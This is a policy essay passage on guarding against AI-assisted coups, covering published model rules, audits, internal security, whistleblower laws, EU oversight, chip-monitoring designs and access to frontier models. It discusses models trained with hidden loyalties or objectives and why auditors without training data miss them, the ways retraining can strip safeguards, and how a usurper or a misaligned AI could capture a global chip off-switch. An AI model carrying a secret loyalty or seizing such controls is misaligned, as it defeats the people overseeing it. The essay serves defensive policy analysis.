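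Companies can at least publish the rules that they train their models to follow, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do. Davidson and colleagues want these rules to cover coups explicitly, for example by requiring models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass a company's security or build a secret loyalty into a model. Outsiders can then compare a model's behaviour with its published rules. But much of what a plotter needs looks like ordinary lobbying or security research, and a model that sees one conversation at a time may not recognise the pattern. Companies would therefore have to keep logs and have people review them. Davidson and colleagues also suggest that models alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. This would produce false alarms, and staff might resent it, but a plotter could not easily persuade a model not to report them.

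Published rules do not reveal a loyalty that the model hides. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. The teams with access to the training data succeeded, but a team that could only question the model did not. This fits what Lamerton and Roger found with narrow loyalties. Davidson and colleagues conclude that auditors need the data, the training code and the record of who changed it. Companies will be reluctant to give outside auditors their most valuable secrets. An internal team could do the deepest checks instead, but it would work for the executive it was supposed to investigate.

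That is also why ordinary security is not enough. Most security keeps outsiders out, while the greatest danger here comes from senior people who can demand an exemption. Davidson and colleagues suggest four measures that would bind executives too:

- Different teams write the model's rules, prepare its training data and run the training.
- At least two people review every change to the code.
- Nobody can use a version without safeguards unless several people agree.
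- The company computes a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and stores copies in several safe places.

The fingerprint would expose tampering after training, but not a loyalty that someone had trained in from the start, because the fingerprint would already include it. Further training is another weak point, since researchers retrain models every day for legitimate reasons and can remove safeguards in the process. These measures also slow people down, so a company in a race will be tempted to drop them, and is more likely to keep versions that cause little delay.

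Employees need protection if they are to report what they see. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report export violations (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), but the House still had to consider it. California passed a law in 2025 that protects some AI company staff who report catastrophic risks. Someone who discovered a coup plot would probably first notice something these measures cover, such as missing chips or a false safety report, even though neither measure is about coups.

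The European Commission is the most powerful outside body that can examine frontier models without answering to the US president. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, where a secret loyalty could do the most harm. And if an American company were helping its own government stage a coup, the threat of losing European customers might not deter it much.

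A determined leader could abolish many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that he could not remove all of them alone, since a government cannot rewrite its contract with an AI company unilaterally, and other powerful people would object to losing their own oversight. They also think that many usurpers would be opportunists who might never try without an easy chance. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic only partly supports their point about contracts, because the government could still find another supplier even though it could not change the contract.

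### When the monitor becomes the chokepoint

Suppose a government built a system that could find every advanced AI chip in the world and switch it off. The system would be very useful against smugglers and misaligned AI. It would also pass all three of Fishman's tests for a chokepoint, because one operator would control it, nobody could replace the chips for years, and the operator could leave its own data centres running. Export controls cannot disable chips that a rival already has, but this system could. A usurper who captured it might not need any other lead in AI.

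Nobody has built such a system, and supporters of the Chip Security Act insist that they don't want one. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the act forbids kill switches, but the sentence it quotes says only that nobody may read the act as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that stops chips from working in the wrong place. That wording would not stop a company or a later government from adding one. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that regulators could eventually combine location data with the power to lock or slow chips remotely.

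Buyers who believe a chip has a remote off switch, even because of a rumour, will look for other chips, and monitoring will then cover fewer of the chips in use. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia in July 2025 over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Opponents of the act also recall the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which was meant to encrypt phone calls while leaving a way in for the police. A researcher found a major flaw in it in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used it, according to *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* (Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law). The comparison is a little unfair to a ping check, which does not need to read any data on the chip, but much fairer to a remote off switch, which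 an attacker could use against everyone at once.

There are three broad ways to organise a monitor.

| Design | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Central:** one body watches and acts | Fast, with few gaps | Whoever captures it controls everything |
| **Shared:** several bodies see the data, and several must agree to act | One corrupt member cannot act alone | Slow, and a single member may be able to block it |
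| **Dispersed:** each country or company watches its own systems | Nothing for a usurper to capture | Gaps between them, and nobody watches the local ruler |

CSET recommends making one organisation responsible for tracking exported chips, so that it would know where each chip should be even after several resales. A certified third party would run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. This arrangement makes sense for catching smugglers, but the Commerce Department would certify the third party, so a president who wanted the data could try to get it by putting pressure on the department.

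The International Atomic Energy Agency can measure a country's uranium and report what it finds, but it cannot shut down a reactor. This leaves governments able to stop cooperating, as Iran did when it removed 27 of the agency's cameras in 2022. Bollinger and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI, an international network of monitors independent of the companies and of any one country. It would work mostly from public information and could start with charitable funding. They accept that public information is not enough to detect a loss of control in real time or with much confidence, so the network would also need some data from cloud companies. That data would show a good deal about who uses AI and for what, and the network would have to keep governments from using it against their critics.

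Sharing the power to act is harder, but possible. Volunteers from several countries hold the credentials for a key that protects the internet's address system, and at least three of the seven assigned to a site must take part before anyone can use it. An off switch for AI could work the same way, although governments would disagree about a shutdown far more often than engineers disagree about a routine key ceremony. It would also matter what happens when nobody acts. Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless someone regularly renews their permission. Whoever controlled the renewals could disarm an opponent by withholding them, and if control were shared, a member could do the same by refusing to vote.

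On balance, shared monitoring without a common off switch looks safest. Every data centre already has an off switch controlled by its owner, and computing power spread among many owners could help stop a usurper. The best argument for a common switch is that a misaligned system might be running in thousands of places, and the owners might be too slow to act. People who think that danger is much more likely than a human coup have good reason to prefer a common switch, but they would still have to explain how to keep an ambitious president or the AI from gaining control of it.

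### Who should have the strongest models

The same conflict arises over access to the models. Some people want the United States to merge its leading AI companies into one project. That could end the race between them, free up money for safety work and make the models harder to steal. Davidson and colleagues warn that it would leave no equally capable rival to check the project's models for secret loyalties, and would make the whole government dependent on one supplier. If a merger went ahead anyway, they would want several companies to sell access to the models. They would also want courts and legislators to oversee the project, and perhaps the legislature to approve its senior appointments.

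Spreading access has a cost of its own. If each organisation with a dangerous model had a 1 per cent chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one of n organisations would do so is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 1 per cent for one organisation, 10 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for a hundred. By this measure a monopoly is safest. But it leaves out what happens after the misuse, when everyone else has to resist without a comparable model.

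Whether sharing a capability helps depends on whether having it protects people from others who have it. Good strategic advice does. A legislature with an adviser as clever as the president's has a better chance of seeing through his plans, and a court could use such an adviser to test his legal arguments. A second copy of a biological weapon's design protects nobody. Hacking ability is in between, because defenders can use it to repair their software, but only if they get it before attackers do and have time to finish.

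Davidson and colleagues divide access along similar lines. Strategic advice would go to almost everyone, including every political party and foreign governments. Hacking tools would go first to the people who protect important systems, and several other parties would monitor their use. Employees and auditors would get the AI that does AI research, so that no executive could give an AI a loyalty they couldn't detect. Weapons research would stay within a small group supervised by several branches of government. Their firmest rule is that no capability should belong to a single actor. A company could withhold a capability from everyone, including itself, but its safeguards would then have to hold, because the first person to get around them would be the only one who had it.
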